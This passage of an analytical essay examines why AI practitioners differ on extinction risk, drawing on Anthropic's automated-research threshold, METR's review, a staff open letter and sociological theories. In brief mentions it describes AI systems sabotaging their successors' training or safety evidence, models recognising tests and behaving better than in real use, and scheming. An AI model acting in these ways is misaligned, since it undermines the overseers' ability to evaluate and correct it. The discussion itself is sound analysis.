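The email summariser's team could do the same on a small scale by deciding in advance how many dropped deadlines would delay a release. But the team can count the harm itself, whereas Anthropic has to test for an ability that would come before the harm.

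The threshold for sabotage is close to the usual takeover scenario. It covers AI systems inside an AI company that interfere with how their successors are trained, or with the evidence about whether they are safe. But the precautions Anthropic recommends include code review, monitoring and limits on what each system can access, which are ordinary tasks that an engineer can do without believing that a takeover is likely.

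Automated research is on the list because it could bring the other dangers closer very quickly. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI to improve at double the usual rate, probably because AI is doing much of the research.

"Double the rate" means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year a company trains its models with three times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement overall. Two such years would give an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), so doubling the rate means achieving that in one year. The company must compare its rate of progress with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of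 models. The trend must also seem likely to speed progress up even more.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said the pace had less than doubled. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read a private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private figures that the pace had increased by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold.

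METR also made its own estimate. Over 11 weeks, it examined test results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. These results varied too much for anyone to say with confidence whether 1.97 was below 2.

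Anthropic disclosed the news in documents for investors because it was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. On 2 November it told them that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met it, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, as Zinner reports. On 9 November, Anthropic had said in a published document that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. This is consistent with the statement a day later, which was about where the company's research was heading rather than about a single model.

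It makes sense for a company to act on expectations, because test results show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. A company that waits for the results may take precautions too late. Anthropic admitted to investors that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

But expectations are hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much faster it expected progress to become, or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. According to Zinner, the removed evidence included forecasts of how future models would perform.

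Meeting the threshold did not stop development. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how an earlier version of the policy paired each level of ability with safeguards the company had to have in place and a commitment to pause. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped this commitment. The company reasoned that if careful companies stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic now plans to log all its critical AI development work, use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by insiders, including AI systems, do more security research, and test its models' behaviour more thoroughly. In November it was still working out what else meeting the threshold should mean.

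A published framework doesn't prove that a company's staff believe in the danger, partly because California now requires large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, before that law existed, so legal duty can't have been the original reason for publishing it. The framework also changes what the staff have to think about. Someone at Anthropic had to use data to decide, by a deadline, whether AI research was approaching a dangerous speed. An ordinary model card wouldn't make the summariser's team ask a similar question.

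### What staff see, and why they stay

Comments on the July statement suggest that people who work on these models are also concerned because the models keep surprising them. Matthew Rahtz of Google had spent three years evaluating what AI can do and still found the recent pace "a shock". Stephanie Chan, also of Google, had been repeatedly surprised over several years, despite adjusting her predictions each time. Todd's review of forecasts showed that many others had been surprised too.

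Staff also see at work some of the behaviour that other people know only from warnings. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon says that models noticing when they are being tested is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". This is an immediate problem for anyone running the tests in a safety framework, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Most academics and product engineers have less reason to deal with it.

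The most detailed account of what staff believe comes from the journalist Jasmine Sun. She interviewed researchers at frontier companies off the record for about an hour each, and described the results to the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026. She asked the researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades. Almost all of them, whatever their politics, had no idea. They expected AI to displace huge numbers of workers within a few years and thought the young would suffer most.

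Some also thought AI might kill everyone, but Sun found much wider agreement about jobs. This is partly because she asked about a teenager's future, which naturally leads to careers. Her account still suggests that not everyone at a frontier company thinks mainly about extinction. Sun doesn't say how many people she interviewed, and some were her friends or acquaintances, so her account is better evidence of the range of opinions than of how common each one is.

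Sun describes several reasons why worried people stay. Some are optimistic about what AI could do for humanity. Others think somebody will build it whatever they do. Some want to be financially secure before AI creates a "permanent underclass" of people whose work has lost its value. A few are indifferent to human control or would prefer AI to take over. One influential person told Sun that his real worry was that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge. She doesn't think this view is common inside the companies.

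The explanation is simpler for people who work on safety. Hubinger's job is to find ways of aligning AI, so a high estimate of the danger gives him a reason to stay. This reasoning applies less well to someone like Coxon, who was helping to make the models more powerful. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reports Coxon's view that Anthropic is racing because it believes it is the only responsible company and so wants to get there first. Coxon told Axios that colleagues were sometimes too afraid of OpenAI or China, which helped to justify pushing ahead.

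Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat a competitor, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually make it do so. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he thought the companies' safety work was genuine but inadequate for the pressure they were under. His complaint resembles those of product teams who see a harm but don't have time to fix it, though on a very different scale.

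The culture of Silicon Valley may also discourage people from acting on their worries. Sun told Qureshi that "doomer" has become such a low-status label that it steers ambitious young people away from safety work. Technical safety research seems less affected, partly because support from Hinton and other pioneers has raised its status. But in the Palisade videos, employees said their companies celebrated people who built new models more than those who urged caution.

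### Is it marketing?

Many critics don't believe the warnings. They usually argue that a product dangerous enough to end the world sounds very powerful, which attracts investors, and that fear leads to regulations only the richest companies can afford to follow. When Amodei called for a slowdown, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of making a case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Sun said that whenever she writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask whether it is "just marketing".

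A related theory is that the calls for a slowdown are a strategic retreat. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, an article first published by The Conversation, suggests several ways the companies could benefit. They might avoid harsher laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could hold back smaller and Chinese competitors. A slowdown would also let the companies earn back some of their spending and give them a respectable excuse if their models stopped improving.

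The last suggestion fits the evidence badly, because METR found that progress at Anthropic was speeding up and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it within a year. The others are more plausible. In September Anthropic's head of public policy called for a national law that would let the government block unsafe models, and for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to countries such as China. The law would restrict Anthropic, but it could hurt smaller companies more, and the export ban would mainly hurt rivals. Leaders can sincerely think a policy is necessary even when it serves their company's interests.

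The marketing theory explains executives' speeches better than it explains Coxon's statements. Anthropic staff must work there for six months before they own any of their shares, and he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he told Axios. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but accusing a company of gambling with people's lives would be an unlikely way to promote it. Hubinger, Marks and Nanda still work for companies that might benefit from hype, so their assurances are less convincing than his resignation.

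Anthropic's share prospectus offers another test of whether warnings of extinction are a sales pitch. If fear of extinction attracted investors, the prospectus would presumably emphasise it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that the document mentions existential risk only briefly and is written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. This counts against the sales pitch explanation, at least for investors. The brief mention isn't much evidence of sincerity either, since companies list every danger they can think of in case shareholders later sue. And if the warnings are really aimed at regulators, the tone of a prospectus is weak evidence about the motive behind them.

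Some leaders were worried about extreme risk before they had AI products to sell. In February 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, Altman wrote in a blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. But in late 2023, when OpenAI was famous and growing fast, he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct. His public position has changed with circumstances, so it isn't a reliable guide to what he privately believes.

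The staff could also be sincere and wrong. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport suspects that they have absorbed a Silicon Valley ideology in which superintelligent AI will either save the world or destroy it. He doubts that systems built on language models can become superintelligent, and thinks the real danger comes from a narrow class of agents that companies equip with hacking tools and leave unsupervised for days. Newport argues that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing these agents and lose almost no revenue. Anthropic evidently expects falling behind to do it more harm than that. Mowshowitz reports that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails.

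Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and argues that the industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else. In his view, technology companies cultivated a myth of brilliant men building things that nobody else can understand, and now seem to believe it themselves. He was dismayed that journalists assumed the people who make AI know best where it leads. His warning against treating staff as forecasters is reasonable, especially as AI researchers' predictions have often been poor. But if Ball and Newport are right, the staff are mistaken in taking catastrophe too seriously, rather than in dismissing it.

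It would be easier to tell marketing from sincere fear if companies had to give something up when they issued warnings. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, proposed such a test on the evening Amodei's essay came out. He challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

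The test is less decisive than it sounds, because a company that sincerely feared catastrophe would also refuse to slow down alone if it thought a more reckless rival would simply overtake it. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks the companies use this argument as an excuse. "If you're doing a very dangerous thing, you should just slow down", he told Reuters. OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in August because of its hacking abilities, and in September held back a more powerful one. Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to let in outside evaluators. But both released new models in the same month that their leaders called for a slower pace, and according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too.

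Small sacrifices like these are consistent with either explanation. A large one would be much harder to explain as marketing, for example if a company delayed its best model for six months while a competitor took its customers. Internal messages would also help distinguish the two explanations, because people planning a publicity campaign would presumably discuss it, and court cases sometimes make such messages public.

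Sun judges whether a worry is hype by checking whether people with different interests share it. She thinks worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons are probably not hype, because she finds that companies, academics, both political parties and independent experts all share them. There is less agreement about extinction, since many academics consider the risk exaggerated. But Hinton, who left Google so that he could speak freely, and Coxon, who gave up his shares, both take it seriously and had less to gain from saying so.

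## What explains the difference between practitioners?

The reasons people give for a belief are not always what led them to it. An engineer who says that people can always switch AI off may have thought it through, or may have heard it from colleagues and never had reason to doubt it. At least six social causes might explain why practitioners differ: daily work, standards of evidence, closeness to the technology, self-interest, group loyalties and ignorance of the arguments. Each explains something, but the two most obvious, closeness and self-interest, suggest that the calmest practitioners would be at frontier companies, and some of the most alarmed people work there.

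No study has compared all six explanations on the same people, so most of the evidence is indirect. Each can explain alarm as well as scepticism, and none can show who is right.

### Daily work

A manager on the email summariser's team can tell an engineer to halve the number of deadlines that summaries leave out, but can't set a similar target for human extinction. If people come to worry mainly about what they are paid to fix, most engineers will gradually stop thinking about extinction without ever deciding that it is unlikely.

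If people mention the risks that their work keeps in their minds, product engineers should rarely mention extinction, and staff who test for dangerous abilities should often mention such dangers. Both seem to be true. Model cards hardly ever mention extinction, while the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include people who work on "Misalignment Preparedness" at OpenAI and "Frontier Risk Evals" at Meta. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, commented that safety teams "have to sprint to prevent new risks to society every few months".

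However, the signatories also include a network engineer and a recruiter, who presumably don't test models for a living. Worry may also be the cause of working in safety rather than the result, since people who are already worried apply for those jobs.

Practitioners' daily work explains how often they think about a harm better than it explains how likely they consider it. An engineer who never thinks about extinction at work can still give it a 5% chance in a survey, as many researchers with little interest in the subject did in 2023.

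The same mechanism could lead alarmed people to overestimate the danger. Someone who spends every week trying to make models misbehave will see more misbehaviour than ordinary use would produce.

### What counts as evidence

Two engineers read the same argument about an AI takeover and agree that nobody has data on the whole chain of events. One puts the chance at 3%. The other treats the takeover like an untested hypothesis in a paper and leaves it out of her thinking. She has no estimate of the chance, though she doesn't believe it is zero and will write down a number if a survey requires one.

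Field borrows a distinction from the researcher Jacob Steinhardt that fits these two. People who take the *engineering* approach start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious, or minor but likely to grow. People who take the *philosophy* approach think about the limit of very advanced systems, and are willing to use thought experiments that would be implausible with today's systems.

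If many practitioners resemble the second engineer, their estimates should change with the format of the question, and demonstrations should affect them more than arguments do. Question format had a very large effect on the public's estimates of extinction risk, but nobody seems to have tested this on AI researchers. Arguments do seem to have little effect. Field's reading passages hardly changed opinions, and the researchers Vael Gates interviewed preferred technical material by other machine-learning researchers to more philosophical writing.

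OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026, and *Pacing the Frontier* came out a week later, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the breach appeared to have caused widespread alarm inside and outside the companies. But the breach can't be the only cause of support for a slowdown, because on 4 June Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause. The AI researcher David Krueger told Nolan that many signatories probably had "a general sense of uneasiness" with several sources.

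Leaving out outcomes that lack data is sensible in a research paper but riskier when making a decision. A cautious business plan for the summariser assumes that few people will buy it, while a cautious plan for its servers assumes that many will. A researcher who omits extinction for lack of evidence is cautious only in the first way, which avoids overestimating an outcome but doesn't prepare for it.

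Alarmed people can make the opposite mistake and be convinced by too little evidence. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* and asked what mistakes their community had made. Relying too much on theoretical arguments was among the most common answers. Experiments don't completely solve this problem. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a paper that compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with failed studies of ape language from 50 years ago. The paper warns that worried researchers may read too much into behaviour that looks rogue.

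### The certainty trough

It seems natural that the people closest to a technology would trust it most, and that those who know nothing about it would fear it. MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, calls this an oversimplification. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist, had studied how people judged the accuracy of nuclear missiles, and he divided them into three groups:

- **Producers of the knowledge**, such as the engineers who designed and tested guidance systems. They knew about the awkward results and rough assumptions, so they were fairly uncertain.
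- **Committed users**, such as officials who supported the missile programme but relied on other people's tests. They mostly heard the conclusions, and were the most certain.
- **Outsiders**, who felt alienated from the programme or preferred a rival technology. They were the least certain. Barry Goldwater, the 1964 presidential candidate, favoured bombers and publicly doubted that the missiles were accurate.

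Uncertainty about a technology is fairly high among the people closest to it, falls to a low point called the *certainty trough* among its committed users, and is highest among the people furthest from it.

Staff who train frontier models would be the producers, and the summariser's engineers, who build on a model they didn't train, would be committed users. If the trough applies here, those engineers would be surer than the frontier staff that AI will stay under control, which fits what people in the two groups say in public. Field's industry respondents were also slightly more inclined than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated (an average of 3.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27). But fewer than 20 respondents came from industry, and Field didn't separate frontier companies from the rest.

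The trough is harder to apply to outsiders. For Goldwater, the only question was whether the missiles would hit their targets. With AI, people can doubt that it will become powerful, which makes them less worried, or doubt that it will stay under control, which makes them more worried. One of Field's respondents thought that neural networks could never produce AGI, and also that it was inappropriate to let one drive a vehicle. This person sees little danger from AGI because they trust AI very little.

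Lahsen studied scientists who build climate models and found that producers and users were hard to tell apart, because several groups contributed to each model. The modellers were also sometimes worse than users at noticing their models' shortcomings.

Both problems arise with AI. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that a year earlier he had written his own code, but now he gives Claude high-level instructions and it runs the experiments. He both helps to produce Claude and relies on it. If AI researchers resemble the climate modellers, this closeness could lead them to miss a model's dangers, or equally to miss its limits and expect it to be able to take over sooner than is realistic.

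### Pay, career and self-image

People have a motive to reject the idea that building AI could kill everyone if they own shares in an AI company, have spent ten years learning to build models, or think of themselves as helping others. They can reject it without lying, by checking unwelcome arguments for mistakes more carefully than welcome ones.

There is good evidence that companies' interests affect what they let their staff publish. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. A former employee said that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, so researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. This can make a company seem less worried than its staff are.

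Some staff may also expect to suffer for speaking out. In a copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list made on the day it came out, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, were anonymous, even though senior executives had signed. They may have feared for their careers or wanted to avoid abuse from strangers.

It is less clear that self-interest affects what people believe. In Field's survey, industry staff disagreed more strongly than academics and even safety researchers with the claim that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. This is the opposite of what one might expect from people paid to build AI. But the sample is tiny, and respondents may have given the answer that sounds responsible.

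People who are alarmed about AI have interests too. Safety researchers would have less work if AI turned out to be harmless. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation associated with effective altruism, has given over $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, though Transformer has published an article critical of the community Coefficient Giving funds. Believing that AI could end the world can also flatter those who build it carefully, because it makes them seem very important. Anthropic had called for a pause mechanism in June, so an employee who signed a milder statement in July was agreeing with the company.

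The main weakness of explaining practitioners' views of risk by financial self-interest is that the explanation fits any view. A critic can say that a calm engineer is protecting her salary and that a worried one is advertising her product. To test the explanation, a researcher would have to say in advance which belief is profitable, and for most product engineers neither belief affects their pay much.

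### Who is making the argument

People also reject claims because of who makes them. In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn gave the name *boundary work* to scientists' efforts to separate science from what they don't regard as science, often to protect their authority or funding. One of his examples, the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, drew the boundary differently depending on whom he wanted to keep out. He presented science as practical and based on facts when competing with the clergy for influence, but as pure and theoretical when competing with engineers.

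Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared this reaction to suspicion of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Academics who react this way may never consider the argument itself.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) trace the ideas of the AI safety community to effective altruism, the study of existential risk and *longtermism*, the view that people should give great weight to the distant future. They argue that the community has become an *epistemic community*, a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. It sustains itself through online forums, career advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Their opening example is a computer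 science student who joins a campus group, reads books such as *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and takes a job building language models to reduce the risks from AI. The student eventually notices that the community that shaped these decisions also influences what companies, journalists and governments think about AI.

AI safety researchers do their own boundary work. Many post their results on LessWrong, an internet forum, instead of submitting them to academic conferences. When Krueger asked some of them why, one reason they gave was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." A related forum with stricter membership only admits authors whom existing members trust, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough.

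If the messenger matters this much, the same warning should be better received when a respected insider gives it. Field found weak evidence for this. Of the four passages in the survey, respondents most liked the one by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, though the differences were small.

Academics should also become less dismissive as the subject becomes respectable, and this seems to be happening. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, and applications to one well-known training programme for safety researchers have risen about twentyfold in three years. But in that time AI has also become far more capable and safety jobs more plentiful, so respectability may not be the cause.

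Some critics think group culture explains the alarm. The notes to a podcast episode, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, describe AI safety as a community "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency". They also attribute much of its outlook to American fear of China. The cultural explanation has some merit, since Transformer found that researchers, funders and company staff in the San Francisco area often share offices, friends and partners, which makes it easy for a few ideas to dominate.

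But the community is less uniform than this suggests. Of the 17 experts McLean interviewed, seven at least partly accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI, and two explicitly disagreed with it. Several criticised their own field as insular or lacking independent thought. However, McLean deliberately looked for a range of opinions, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the most pessimistic organisations, was available.

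### Not having heard the arguments

Sceptics may not know the arguments for worrying, though Field's survey gave this explanation only weak support. Another test came on 11 March 2026, when MIRI's president, Nate Soares, gave a public talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote.

For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience the same questions before and after the event. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

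The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Participants chose one of seven ranges. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most participants (61%) didn't change their answer, and those who knew least beforehand changed theirs the most.

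| How much they already knew | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One further person had known nothing at all about the subject.)

Hearing the arguments can make newcomers more worried. But newcomers did not start out with lower estimates than everyone else, as we would expect if ignorance were the main reason for low estimates. Before the talk, how much people knew was not significantly linked to how high they put the risk. Afterwards, those who knew more gave lower estimates on average. The fall in the experts' estimates is weak evidence, since only two of the ten changed their answer.

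This audience was also very different from AI practitioners. About half worked outside universities, 13 were retired, and only eight were faculty members or academic researchers. The survey didn't record how many of them built AI. They had all chosen to attend an evening talk on a book that predicts everyone's death, so engineers who find the subject silly probably stayed away. Their median estimate before the talk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. The Harvard question also included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised their answers.

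The circumstances also made a rise in reported worry more likely. People answered shortly after listening to a persuasive speaker who was also one of the researchers, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some may have felt pressure to report more worry. Nobody checked whether the change lasted. The study is therefore decent evidence that a talk can make interested newcomers more worried, but it does little to show that practitioners are sceptical because of ignorance.

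Ignorance can also contribute to alarm, because a newcomer may have heard the case for worrying but not the best replies to it. In Field's survey, the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar than others with standard machine-learning concepts. Field suggests that they were more interested in future systems than in today's failures, but some of them might worry less if they had built more models.

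### Three groups of practitioners

The table compares what each explanation predicts with what is known about academics, product engineers and frontier-company staff. It lists closeness twice because MacKenzie's version and the common-sense version predict different things.

| | Academic researchers | Product engineers | Frontier-company staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evidence shows | Median estimate of 5% in 2023; few name extinction as their main worry | Rarely mention extinction in their documents; their estimates are unknown | Many senior people publicly worried; most staff silent |
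| Daily work | Depends on their subject | Little thought of extinction (fits) | Worry among those who test for severe dangers (fits, but others worry too) |
| Standards of evidence | Low estimates, or none (partly fits) | The same (untested) | More worry after troubling incidents (fits) |
| Closeness, common-sense version | Less confidence than at frontier companies (doesn't fit) | Less confidence than at frontier companies (doesn't seem to fit) | The most confidence (doesn't fit) |
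| Closeness, certainty trough | Unclear, since academics could belong to any of the three groups | The most confidence (seems to fit) | Some doubt (fits) |
| Interest and identity | Some dismissal (partly fits) | Some dismissal (untested) | The most dismissal (doesn't fit) |
| Group boundaries | Distrust of the safety community (fits, but fading) | Little effect (untested) | Worry where that community is strong (fits) |
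| Unfamiliarity | Dismissal among those who know least (weak support) | Widespread dismissal (untested) | Less dismissal (fits, but worry may have led them to the arguments) |

The column for product engineers contains the most guesswork, because researchers have hardly ever asked them about extinction.

### Why frontier companies don't fit

Chief scientists and founders signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which is hard to explain if being close to a technology makes people trust it and being paid for it makes them defend it. If both were true, frontier staff should be the calmest practitioners, and senior staff with valuable shares should be the calmest among them.

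The two explanations might still be right about most of their colleagues. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces a rough calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatories on 28 July by each company's LinkedIn headcount.

| Company | Signatories | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
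| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

About 96% of staff had not signed, and some of them may think the danger is nonsense, though the count includes salespeople and lawyers and was taken on the day of publication. Mowshowitz adds that far more than 4% of the best-known employees signed. Closeness and interest explain these signers least well, so something else must be affecting them, and there are three main candidates.

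**Selection.** People who already take extreme risk seriously, like the student Ahmed and colleagues describe, may be more likely to join these companies. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote that he had dedicated his career to AGI safety because he believed highly capable AI could go "very well or very badly for humanity". But Kestin and Soares point out that people who think AI is very dangerous may avoid a career in it, and some who become worried leave, as Geoffrey Hinton and Jacob Coxon did. The balance between those joining and those leaving is unknown.

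Private knowledge may explain the difference, because staff can see models and test results that outsiders can't. One of the two models in the Hugging Face breach was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. According to Nolan, OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it, so outsiders may never be able to examine it. If private knowledge is the main cause, people with more access should be more worried, and outsiders should become as worried as staff once companies publish what they know. But the recruiter who signed probably wasn't relying on secret test results, and Transformer reports that some employees have little more access than academics do.

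New employees may also pick up worry about catastrophe from colleagues, which would help explain the recruiter's signature and the differences between companies. Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all work with unreleased models and have money at stake, yet Anthropic's staff signed at three times OpenAI's rate and five times Google's. The true gap with Google DeepMind is probably wider, because the count seems to divide signatories from all of Google by DeepMind's staff alone. Selection and culture can explain such gaps more easily than closeness to the technology, pay or private knowledge can. The statement may also have circulated more widely at Anthropic, whose chief executive signed it.

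Practitioners who share a culture can still hold different opinions. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories disagree with one another. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think current progress was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely.

The statement may also have revealed worries that people already had. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner of Google similarly said that coordination becomes possible once everyone sees that everyone else wants to slow down. If many employees had been worried but assumed that few others were, a public list could make worry seem to have spread suddenly, even if nobody's estimate of the risk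 had changed.

### Why a belief is held, and whether it is true

The *genetic fallacy* is judging a claim true or false by where it came from. An engineer may say a summariser is safe because owning shares in it has biased her, but she may still be right. Her team can check by counting the deadlines it misses. Nobody can run a test like that for an AI takeover, so people are tempted to examine the speaker instead. Sceptics then dismiss worried people as members of a cult, and worried people dismiss sceptics as ignorant or bought.

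The origins of a belief matter when people treat agreement as evidence. If 500 employees had each studied a model separately and found it dangerous, their agreement would be strong evidence. If they had all read the same essay, their agreement would add little to its argument. The same applies to 500 academics who dismiss the risk of extinction because their supervisors did. Selection and shared culture are therefore reasons to give less weight to the number of signatures from frontier companies, while private knowledge is a reason to give it more. Outsiders can't yet tell how much each contributed.

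Ahmed and colleagues consider understanding the AI safety community's culture crucial to evaluating its claims. Understanding that culture helps readers decide how far to trust its members' judgement. But whether a particular AI system will resist being switched off depends on how its developers built and trained it, and on what it can access.
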